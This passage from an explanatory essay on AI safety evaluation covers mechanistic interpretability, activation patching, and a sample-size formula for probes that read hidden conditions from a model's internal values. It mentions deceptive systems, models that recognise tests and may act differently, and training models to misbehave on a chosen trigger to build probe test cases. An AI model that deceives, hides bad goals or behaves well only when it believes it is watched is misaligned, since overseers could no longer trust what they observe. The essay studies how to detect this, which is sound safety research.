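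A deceptive system would not ask for help when it mattered. Plaut agrees, and says his approach is for use in training, where it might produce systems that are unsure of their objective and so have a reason to ask. He does not intend it for catching systems that already have bad goals.

### Evidence from inside the system

Engineers expect a bridge to hold because they know how it works, and some researchers want similar evidence about AI. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that developers should design models with this kind of understanding in mind. It distinguishes methods that find which inputs correlate with an output from mechanistic methods, which reveal the internal computations that cause the output. In activation patching, a mechanistic method, researchers copy some of a network's internal values from one run into another and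 see whether the output changes.

Swapping the internal values that represent the coin in CoinRun might have revealed the problem before anyone moved the coin. If the swap made no difference to the program's moves, the coin was not guiding them. Erasing the coin from the picture would have been an easier way to find this out. Internal methods are more valuable for conditions that testers can't control from outside, such as whether a model represents its situation as a possible test. If researchers could identify the values that form this representation, they could suppress them and see whether the model still behaved well.

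Srivastava calculates what a probe, a device that reads such a condition from a model's internal values, would add. Let γ be the share of ordinary inputs it identifies correctly, plus the share of dangerous ones, minus 1, so that a probe that guesses at random has a γ of zero. To estimate the risk in deployment to within t, with a chance of failure of at most η, it is enough to examine

18 ln(12/η) / (γ² t²)

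inputs. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds has a γ of 0.8, and needs about 62,000 inputs to estimate the risk to within five points with 95% confidence. How rare the condition was in the tests makes no difference. But the testers must be able to draw inputs from deployment, and they must know how accurate the probe is.

Researchers disagree about whether such probes will become good enough. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he hoped to have an "MRI for AI" in five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, replied that years of such work had given little insight into how AI behaves, and noted that Google DeepMind had just made that work a lower priority. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also judge that practically all useful safety assessments so far have examined behaviour.

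Arvan objects that researchers can study a model's insides in only a few of the situations it may meet, just as they can study only some of its behaviour. This is true, and inferences from a known mechanism still face Hume's problem. But knowing the mechanism can help distinguish possibilities that fit the observed behaviour equally well, as the con man's bank records would. Probes of a model's insides are hard to check. To measure how often a probe detects a dangerous condition, researchers need examples of that condition, and they may have to create them by training a model to misbehave when given a signal they have chosen. A probe that detects those cases may miss a condition that arose in training without anyone intending it.
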